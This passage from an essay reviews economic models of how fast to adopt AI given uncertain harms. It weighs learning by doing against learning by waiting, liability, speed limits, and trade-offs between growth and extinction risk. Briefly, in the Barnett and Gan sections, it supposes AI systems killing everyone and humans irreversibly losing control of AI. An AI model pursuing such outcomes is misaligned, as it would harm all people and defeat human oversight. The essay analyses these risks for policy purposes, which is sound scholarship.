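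Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore covers catastrophic risk only if large harms from AI have to come through ordinary adoption, or something equally slow, and institutions use the time this gives them. Those who fear that errors will happen faster than institutions can correct them need a route to large-scale harm that bypasses adoption. They do not need AI to transform the whole economy quickly, so evidence that it is failing to do so would not refute their argument.

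## Economic models of learning about a technology's harms

People can learn about a technology's harms by using it at scale and seeing what goes wrong, which economists call learning by doing. They can also delay wider use while research continues, which is learning by waiting. Economic models of AI regulation support nearly opposite policies depending on which kind of learning they assume. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so the numbers below are illustrations, but they show which assumptions the case for early release needs.

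### Releasing a technology in order to learn

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans makes a formal case that if people can discover AI's harms only through real-world adoption, society should generally adopt it faster so that the harms come to light sooner.

Gans (2024), the manuscript of that article, sets out the model. A single planner decides for the whole of society how much of a technology to adopt in each of two periods. The model uses five quantities:

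- x is the rate of adoption in a period, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).
- b is the benefit of full adoption in one period.
- d is the damage from full adoption in one period if the technology is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would want to keep a technology known to be harmful.
- μ is the planner's initial probability that the technology is harmful.
- δ is the discount factor, the weight she gives to the second period relative to the first.

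This example uses b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If the planner cannot learn, full adoption is worth b − μd per period, so she adopts when μ is below b/d = 0.25.

Gans then assumes that if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x₁, the rate of adoption in that period, so full adoption always reveals the harm. If no harm appears, the planner lowers her probability that the technology is harmful from μ to μ(1 − x₁)/(1 − μx₁). For example, if she starts at 0.3 and adopts half, her probability falls to about 0.18 when no harm appears.

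Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so she can drop the technology after bad news. If she adopts fully at the start, she expects b − μd in the first period. In the second, she gets b if the technology is safe and nothing if it is harmful, because she has stopped using it. Her expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

which is positive as long as μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or about 0.39. Partial adoption never beats both full adoption and none. At μ = 0.3 she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. So even a planner who thinks the technology will probably do more harm than good on average should release it to everyone, because she can stop if it goes badly.

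The answer changes if adoption is irreversible. In this case x₂, the rate of adoption in the second period, can't be lower than x₁, so bad news only tells the planner not to expand. As long as she would expand fully after good news, her expected total is

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The last part is the value of learning. It equals the chance of discovering a harm, μx₁, times the share of the technology she has not yet adopted, 1 − x₁, times the loss she avoids on each unit of that share, d − b, discounted to the present. The value is zero if she adopts nothing, because she learns nothing, and also if she adopts everything, because she has no further adoption to hold back when she learns of the harm.

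The best rate of adoption is therefore often in between:

x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

With the same numbers, the planner adopts fully only if μ is below about 0.15. At μ = 0.2 she adopts about 69%, and at 0.25 she adopts half. Above about 0.29 she adopts nothing, because the expected damage from the trial outweighs what she would learn from it.

These figures follow from Gans's objective functions, but some formulas in the manuscript are inconsistent with those functions. One formula would put the reversible limit at about 0.61, although full adoption has an expected loss of 0.55 at μ = 0.5. Another would give 94% instead of 69% in the irreversible case.

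In this example, being able to withdraw the technology more than doubles the planner's expected total at μ = 0.2, from 0.43 to 0.92. Gans (2024) applied this kind of reasoning in a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which recommended more small-scale experiments with AI and reforms to institutions and infrastructure that would make adoption easier to reverse. These recommendations are quite different from accelerationism. They also bring back the Collingridge dilemma, since very fast adoption may itself make a technology hard to withdraw.

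At μ = 0.2, defences that halve the damage from 4 to 2 raise the immediate expected return on full adoption from 0.2 to 0.6. They also make learning less valuable, because mistakes do less damage. Gans concludes that the more a government intends to invest in limiting harm, the less it needs to learn about harm in advance, whether by rapid adoption or by waiting.

### What changes if people can learn by waiting

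Gans also considers "lab learning", in which information comes from research and doesn't depend on the level of adoption. If the technology is harmful, researchers discover this in the first period with a fixed probability. The planner therefore has no reason to release the technology in order to learn about it. If adoption is reversible, she chooses the same level of adoption in the first period as she would if she could learn nothing. If it is irreversible, she has a reason to hold back, because she may soon learn from research whether she would regret adopting the technology.

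The table shows how much the planner should adopt in the first period, with the same values of b, d and δ. In the last column, research has a 50% chance of exposing a real harm.

| Initial probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
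| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the probability of harm is 0.20, the planner should adopt most of an irreversible technology when use is the only source of information, and none of it when research is a reasonably good source. If the harm is very likely or very unlikely, the source of information does not change her first decision.

Pausing a technology to learn about its harms makes sense only if someone learns about them during the pause. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's study, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Researchers cannot observe in a laboratory how millions of students, teachers and employers will adjust to one another. In the manuscript,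 Gans accepts that advance testing is common for drugs, medical treatments and building materials, where test results are a good guide to effects in use.

The balance between testing before release and learning from use probably differs from one harm to another, even for a single AI system. Researchers can test before release whether a model writes working malicious code, but not whether ten years of using it will leave people worse at writing. A regulator could reasonably require the malicious-code test and still let the public discover the effects on writing, provided somebody is measuring them.

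### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the main model of learning by waiting. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If so, each sector using it suffers damage, and some sectors cannot switch back.

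In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether a disaster is coming only as time passes. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. They justify this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. They also chose it for simplicity, and they mention experiments in a few sectors as a topic for later work.

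The planner should adopt the technology in a sector when the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In a version that leaves out differences in how well the technology suits each sector, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the gain in output from switching to the new technology. On the right, μ is again the probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the loss from being stuck with the new technology for ever. The sector loses the old technology's output, and each unit of new output does damage of D, for a net loss of D − 1 per unit. The yearly discount rate is ρ, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. Sectors with a small D should adopt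 first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's output advantage grows.

Surprisingly, if a technology's damage is large and grows with its power, a faster-improving technology (one with a higher g_N) should be adopted more slowly after an initial period. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year forever, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Most of the benefits of a faster-improving technology also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them.

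Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance of disaster at the start. If the disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The best path to full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Their formula implies that after 20 years, about 5% of sectors should be using the new technology if it grows at the faster rate, compared with 3% at the slower rate. After 30 years the order reverses, with 14% at the faster rate and 29% at the slower rate.

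This result is too uncertain to serve as a forecast of how long AI ought to take. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to include lesser misuses. The 60-year figure also depends on growth continuing forever at a rate just below the discount rate, which makes any permanent loss enormous. They describe huge uncertainty about the values and say readers should interpret the conclusions with caution.

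Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that the result reverses if the damage does not grow with the technology. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much faster overall. Growing damage is a plausible assumption for cyberattacks, since a more capable system can help attackers do more harm, but it is less plausible for a flaw that better versions of the technology remove.

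### Testing on some users before releasing to everyone

In Gans's model, a release to 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm, so small trials seem nearly useless. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that small releases are much more informative. In its model, a developer or a regulator can first run a beta test with a limited number of users and then decide whether to release the system to everyone.

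Some economic models assume that the chance of learning about a technology's harms rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly afterwards. For example, the chance might equal the square root of the share of people who have access, so a test on 1% of the population has a 10% chance of producing information, and one on 25% has a 50% chance. Since each tester also exposes other people to harm, it is best to stop expanding the test when the expected damage from another user exceeds the value of the information gained.

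If the expected harm is low enough, their planner skips the test and releases the system to everyone. Otherwise she tests it first. The test group is larger if the information would be more valuable later and smaller if the test itself is more harmful. This is a precise version of Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". In their model, the need to learn this way is a reason to ship to a limited group first if the expected harm is high.

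The three economists report that when they first presented the work, many people found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a firm doing so.

They model irreversible release crudely, by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator must permit or forbid the system at once. That makes sense if even a small test would commit society permanently. But a company can let a thousand people use a model on its own servers and learn from that test before it publishes the weights, which is the irreversible step. Gans's version, in which only the part already adopted is irreversible, fits this case better, although it probably understates how much a small test would reveal.

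### Firms that bear only part of the harm

So far the decision-maker has counted every benefit and every harm. A firm has less reason to count all the harm, because some of it falls on people outside the firm. Economists call such harm an external cost.

Suppose an AI system is worth 5 to each user, and each user's access causes an expected harm of 0.1 to each of 100 people. The total harm of 10 per user exceeds the benefit, so nobody should have access. But if the firm bears only the same harm as any other member of the public, it expects to lose 0.1 from each sale and can charge up to 5, so it sells. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer that bears none of the external harm doesn't even test its product, as long as customers will pay for it.

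Harm to its own users restrains the firm somewhat better, because people pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. But this works only if they expect the harm. If a chatbot slowly weakens its users' memory and they ignore this when deciding whether to buy, the firm can charge the full price. Guerreiro and colleagues find that ignoring such harm widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for society.

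Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar conclusion about timing. In one illustration, each firm counts only the square root of the damage, so damage of 4 counts as 2. With the slower-growing technology, their formula implies that a firm adopts after about 29 years, when the best time is after nearly 40. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, AI-generated disinformation could be profitable for social media companies while doing great damage to democracy, so the sector that should adopt last might adopt first.

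The obvious remedy is liability, which More and Thierer both rely on. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, a firm makes the best choice without a regulator if it must pay for all the harm it causes and agrees with everyone else about the risks. This supports permissionless innovation, because the firm may know far more about its product than an official does.

Liability works less well if the firm is too optimistic. Say a product brings benefits of 8 and, by society's estimate, an expected harm of 10. A firm that thinks the harm is half as likely expects to pay only 5, so it releases the product. Bankruptcy law further weakens the firm's incentive to avoid harm by capping its losses at its assets. A firm with $100 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage creates $10 million of expected harm but expects to lose only $1 million.

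Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability in that field. The fall shows that paying for harm afterwards has drawbacks as a substitute for regulation. It doesn't show by itself that the change was a mistake, since some of the lost implants might have been dangerous.

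A government can instead tax firms in advance, based on the harm it expects. Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal tax covers the part of the expected damage that the firm would ignore, so it differs by sector, and officials would need to know a lot to set it. A single rate for all sectors can slow adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. They therefore suggest letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than leaving firms alone.

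Another problem with advance taxes in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is that, to get the size of the test right, the tax has to correct for how optimistic each developer is, and only the developer knows that. Developers who would pay less by sounding worried have a reason to do so, and a simple tax per user can then be right only on average. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to set the size of the test and approve or refuse the full release after seeing the results. This policy also works if developers cannot pay for all the damage.

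This result rests on the premises that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that every outcome should be judged by the regulator's beliefs. Techno-optimists would reject both. If the developers are right about the risks and the regulator is too worried, the same rule holds back good products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little. They also mention that dominant firms may capture the regulator and that the cost of compliance could stifle innovation.

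### A limit on how fast a technology can scale

In the most general of these models, from *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), information arrives both as a firm scales up a technology and as time passes at a given scale. The two kinds of learning may interact. For example, a side-effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a large, short trial nor a small, long one would find it. Scaling up is irreversible, but waiting delays the technology's benefits.

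The firm in this model is more willing than society to take risks, either because it ignores part of the harm or because it would collect an unusually large share of the gains. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator cannot tell how much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy has the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the firm might be learning and all preferences that make it more willing than society to take risks.

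The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology at each date if she controlled it and had only public information. She sets that as the maximum, though the firm can always go more slowly. The next limit depends on what people learn in the meantime. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this quarter and five million the next if no serious problem appears.

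The firm's freedom to go slower than the limit allows is important to the proof. If the firm has no private information, the limit gives society the same outcome as it would get with the regulator in control. If the firm knows more than the regulator, it may stop short of the limit. Since the firm is more eager to scale than society is, any information that makes it hold back is also enough reason for society to want it to. So the firm's private knowledge can only improve the outcome.

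Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, for technologies with a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that combines this guarantee with consistency over time. A regulator who announces a different rule will at some point do better by abandoning it, and a firm that foresees this can exploit it. The speed limit avoids this problem because it already reflects what the regulator would want at each date. The result still holds if slower scaling gives people time to develop safety measures, which they note would be a further advantage.

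The policy resembles pacing more than a pause, and it could be fairly permissive if scaling produces useful information and early evidence is good. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and the policy may not give the best result on average. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what society wants. Officials who get more blame for accidents than for delays would set the limit too low, and a firm's freedom to go slower than the limit would not correct that. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

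### What the models leave out

All these models depend on people detecting harms in time to change a decision. Gans assumes that full adoption exposes any real harm within one period. If it exposed only half of real harms, perhaps because the rest take decades to appear, the highest probability of harm at which full adoption makes sense in the reversible example would fall from about 0.39 to about 0.30. If it exposed only a tenth, that threshold would be about 0.26, barely above the 0.25 that applies with no learning.

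Treating the absence of observed harm as proof of safety is worse than learning nothing. Suppose a planner starts with a 0.3 probability that a technology is harmful, adopts it fully and sees no harm. If she believes that any harm would have appeared by then, she concludes that the technology is safe. But if only one harm in ten appears that early, the correct probability is still about 0.28, and she should withdraw the technology. A planner who learns by waiting can make the same mistake, because a decade without observed harm is evidence of safety only if someone has been looking and the harm was likely to appear by then.

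Another simplification in these models is that a single planner makes the decisions. Real governments can watch what happens in other countries, and Gans notes that this tends to produce too little experimentation, because each country bears the risks of its own trial while others also learn from it. The models also add everyone's gains and losses together, as Wildavsky does. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that governments can use cash transfers to achieve any distribution of income they want, which governments rarely do in practice.

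Finally, the models assume that damage is finite and that society survives it. They can in principle represent a very large harm. If d is 1,000 instead of 4, Gans's planner should adopt a reversible technology only when the probability of harm is below about 0.19%. She then has to know whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a hundred, and neither small trials nor expert opinion is likely to settle that. If the damage has no upper limit, the expected loss may be infinite at any probability above zero, and the calculation then gives no useful guidance on how much risk to accept. If the harm is extinction, there is no second period in which to use what was learned, so economists who study that risk use different models, which weigh the chance of extinction against the value of faster growth.

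## How much speed is worth when the benefits are large

If advanced AI would cure diseases and raise incomes, then some people die each year for lack of it. Andreessen asserts this without estimating how many. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is a little over 60 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of the present population, while extinction would kill everyone. So if only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

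Delay also reduces income. If AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, starting a year late leaves people about 7% poorer at every later date than they would have been.

The 0.7-point figure rests on assumptions that favor speed. AI would not prevent every death from the day it arrived, because researchers have to test treatments and hospitals have to deliver them. If it prevented a third of deaths at first, the break-even point would be about 0.25 points. Also, most people who die in a given year are old. If saving them added ten years to each life, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point measured in years of life would be below 0.2 points. But if AI could restore old people to youthful health, they would lose as much by dying as the young do, and the 0.7-point figure would still hold.

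### Whose lives count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached a very different answer because he counted everyone who might ever live. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle our supercluster of galaxies and support ten billion people around each of its roughly ten trillion stars. On those assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even when delay means losing enormous benefits. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years removes a tiny part of the time in which people could live in them, whereas extinction removes all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. (If people could use the galaxies for a billion years, 1% of that time is ten million years.) By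 the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

This break-even point is about seven million times lower than the one for present people, and no evidence about AI could close a gap of that size. The disagreement is moral and concerns whether people never being born is a loss comparable to existing people dying. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with a "person-affecting" view, who cares mainly about people who exist or will exist, has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive die of old age before the benefits arrive. He thought such a person should therefore put more emphasis on speed.

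Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI, argues that policymakers should give very distant effects little weight. He points out that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next thirty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what a policy will do over billions of years. Hardly anyone would accept a devastating war now because someone calculated that it would benefit people in the very distant future. He would therefore judge AI policy mainly by its effects on people alive today, as he thinks we judge most other policies.

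Barnett also argues that *Astronomical Waste* fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. A large enough asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this outcome an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he thinks we should weigh it against the billions of lives AI could save or improve. He would accept a year's delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, and he would reject a decade's delay that cut it by one. Both choices fit the break-even calculation, since a decade of deaths equals about 7% of the present population. He doubts that delay would achieve even that much, because he thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely and that technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer mainly through use.

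Extinction is an exception to the rule that distant effects are unpredictable. Nobody knows how a housing law will affect people in 2500, but if everyone dies in 2030, there will be no people in 2500. Barnett's reply that AI systems would carry on works only for someone who thinks the existence of those systems would be valuable and doesn't mind whether humans have descendants. It is unclear whether such systems would even be conscious.

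A critic of Barnett needs to look only a century ahead, not billions of years. About 130 million children are born each year, so roughly 13 billion people will be born over the next century if that rate continues. Counting them alongside people alive now lowers the break-even point from 0.7 points to about 0.3. The benefits to people alive today are also hard to predict, because they depend on AI ending most deaths within a few years of its arrival, which no technology has ever done.

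### Bostrom's case for moving fast and pausing late

In his 2026 essay, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of analysis and works out the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year estimate. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years,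 the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A more useful model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Call the initial risk p₀ and the continuous rate at which research reduces it r. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

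If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
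| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very productive, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is usually little reason to wait. Long delays make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

By assuming a constant death rate, the model greatly overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average remaining life of 40 years, it has one person in 40 die each year, more than three times the current rate of about 0.7%. Most of those deaths would actually come decades later. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the current death rate raises the best delay from eight months to over eleven years. That delay is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the current rate is a much better guide to how many people would die in the first few years of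 waiting.

Bostrom then adds discounting of the future, better quality of life after the launch, and risk aversion. He finds that these change the best delay but not the general pattern. The timing of safety research matters more. He expects this research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the work. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up earlier development to get there sooner, a combination he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

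This supports the accelerationist position until the system exists and counts against it afterwards. The pause also has to happen, and Bostrom writes that it is currently unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A company with a three-month lead that pauses for a year will be overtaken unless its rivals pause too. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as research moving to less cooperative countries, or computing power accumulating and making later progress more abrupt. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

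Critics doubt that readers will remember this caveat. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read the essay as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he called abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite the essay as vague support for acceleration, even though it was "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". A reply defended the essay as a study of one component of a more plausible moral view.

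An average life expectancy also hides who would gain from launching early. An 85-year-old with heart failure may have little to lose from this, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer launch. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait. But the launch would impose the same risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it.

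### What a year of delay buys

All these calculations depend on how much safety a year of delay produces, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario covers the period between the full automation of software engineering and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in the scenario and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

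In the scenario, a developer that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the danger of any given model every 2.9 months. Gan considers a developer that does safety research first and then follows its original development plan. Because computing power quadruples each year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for the plan, instead of half, and can use the savings for more safety research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the central estimate. Customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

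Loss of control might not kill everyone, so the fall of 67 points can't be compared directly with the break-even figure of 0.7. Still, a year's delay would be well worthwhile if the scenario were even roughly right. If safety research achieved nothing, the same delay would lead to deaths without preventing any. The AI Futures Project's numbers are judgments, and Gan uses them to show how the policy works, not to estimate how productive safety research is.

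### Jones on income, risk aversion and longer lives

Weighing higher incomes against extinction requires a common measure. The economist Charles Jones provides one in his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's simple model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year society uses it. Society chooses how many years to run it and, if it survives, keeps the resulting income forever. Jones values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and raises consumption by 10%, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never start.

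As people get richer, they value another year of life more highly relative to another dollar. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), which here measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income is worth the same as the last, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and society should stop after about four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk.

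Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI or not, with all the extinction risk coming at once. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite income | Infinite income, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

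When γ is 2 or more, even infinite income adds little to well-being, because money can raise well-being only up to a limit. With γ at 2, the average American has a well-being of 6, and infinite income would raise it only to 7. That gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of the same gain, which in this example halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

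Longer lives make a much larger difference than higher incomes because extra years don't lose value the way extra income does. In the table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as having the same units, since both are chances of dying. So the economic case for accepting a large risk rests much more on medicine than on income. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless she is unusually tolerant of risk.

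In Jones's analysis, if AI brings only income, a planner who cares more about future generations accepts less risk, much as in Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If AI also halves the death rate, the risk that planner accepts rises above 90%, because all the future generations would live longer too. This second result seems to conflict with Bostrom's argument only because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If society could have the same longer lives ten years later at half the risk, a planner who cared about distant generations would wait.

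Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research and the option of delaying until the risk is lower. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) adds both, and new code released after a 2025 correction shows that pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept lower risks than those in the table.

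### When faster growth lowers total risk

The argument so far has assumed that stagnation is safe for humanity as a whole, though not for the individuals who die. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. If nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten civilisation, permanent stagnation leaves it exposed to them for ever, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

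In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Say civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk is 1% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 22%. The yearly risk may rise sooner, which could alarm people at the time, but the total risk is lower. If no safer stage ever comes, catastrophe is inevitable at either speed.

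Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect a safer stage. In a second model, new technology makes people richer but also more dangerous to themselves, and a government can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society spends little on safety because it needs the money for other things, but as it grows richer, it gets less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends more. If extra income loses its value quickly enough, as with the higher values of γ in Jones's model, the yearly risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Economists call this path a Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings its safer period forward.

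Speed lowers the total risk only if protective technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technologies accelerate. With one choice of numbers, civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely at the slower pace and no chance at the faster one. Faster AI development could also reduce the chance of survival if laws, treaties and safety research didn't keep up.

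The danger also has to come from living with a technology, not from inventing it. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, speed brings the danger forward without changing the total risk. If inventing many things at once makes each one riskier, speed increases the total risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Some growth is still safer than none as long as existing technologies pose any risk, according to the same passage.

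The newsletter Faster, Please! titled its account of this work *AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*. The abstract of the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), makes the more careful claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and possibly high. This leaves open whether AI is now developing slower or faster than that rate.

Even someone who cares only about long-term survival can justify delaying AI. If other existential risks add up to 0.1% a year, and advanced AI would remove them, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. That threshold is far higher than the ten-millionth of a percentage point in the *Astronomical Waste* calculation, which left out the danger of waiting, but lower than the threshold for someone who cares only about people alive today.

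The strongest objection is to the assumption that a government will spend more on safety as it gets richer. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 draft of the work, Carl Shulman argued that countries may build dangerous technologies for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise write that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. Companies can face the same problem. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that in a large enough market, firms will race to build human-level AI even when they expect success to leave them worse off. If rivalry determines the level of safety, countries and companies may just use greater wealth to race faster.

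### Speeding up protection first

These calculations mostly treat the pace of technology as a single number, but governments and investors can speed up some technologies without speeding up others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research would. Bostrom proposed this approach in his 2002 paper on existential risks and called it differential technological development. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

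In the earlier example, a dangerous stage of 50 years with a 1% yearly risk gave a 39% chance of catastrophe. Halving the yearly risk through better defences lowers that chance to 22%, as does doubling the speed of all technology. If the dangerous technologies alone advance faster and the yearly risk doubles, the chance rises to 63%. The effect of faster progress therefore depends heavily on which technologies speed up.

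In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that delaying technology usually does a lot of harm, but he objected to accelerating everything equally. He proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which would favour technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He also wants defences that don't require a powerful central authority, because that authority could become a threat.

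In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin went beyond defences and suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical point, to give people time to prepare. Few accelerationists would accept that, though it is similar to Bostrom's late pause.

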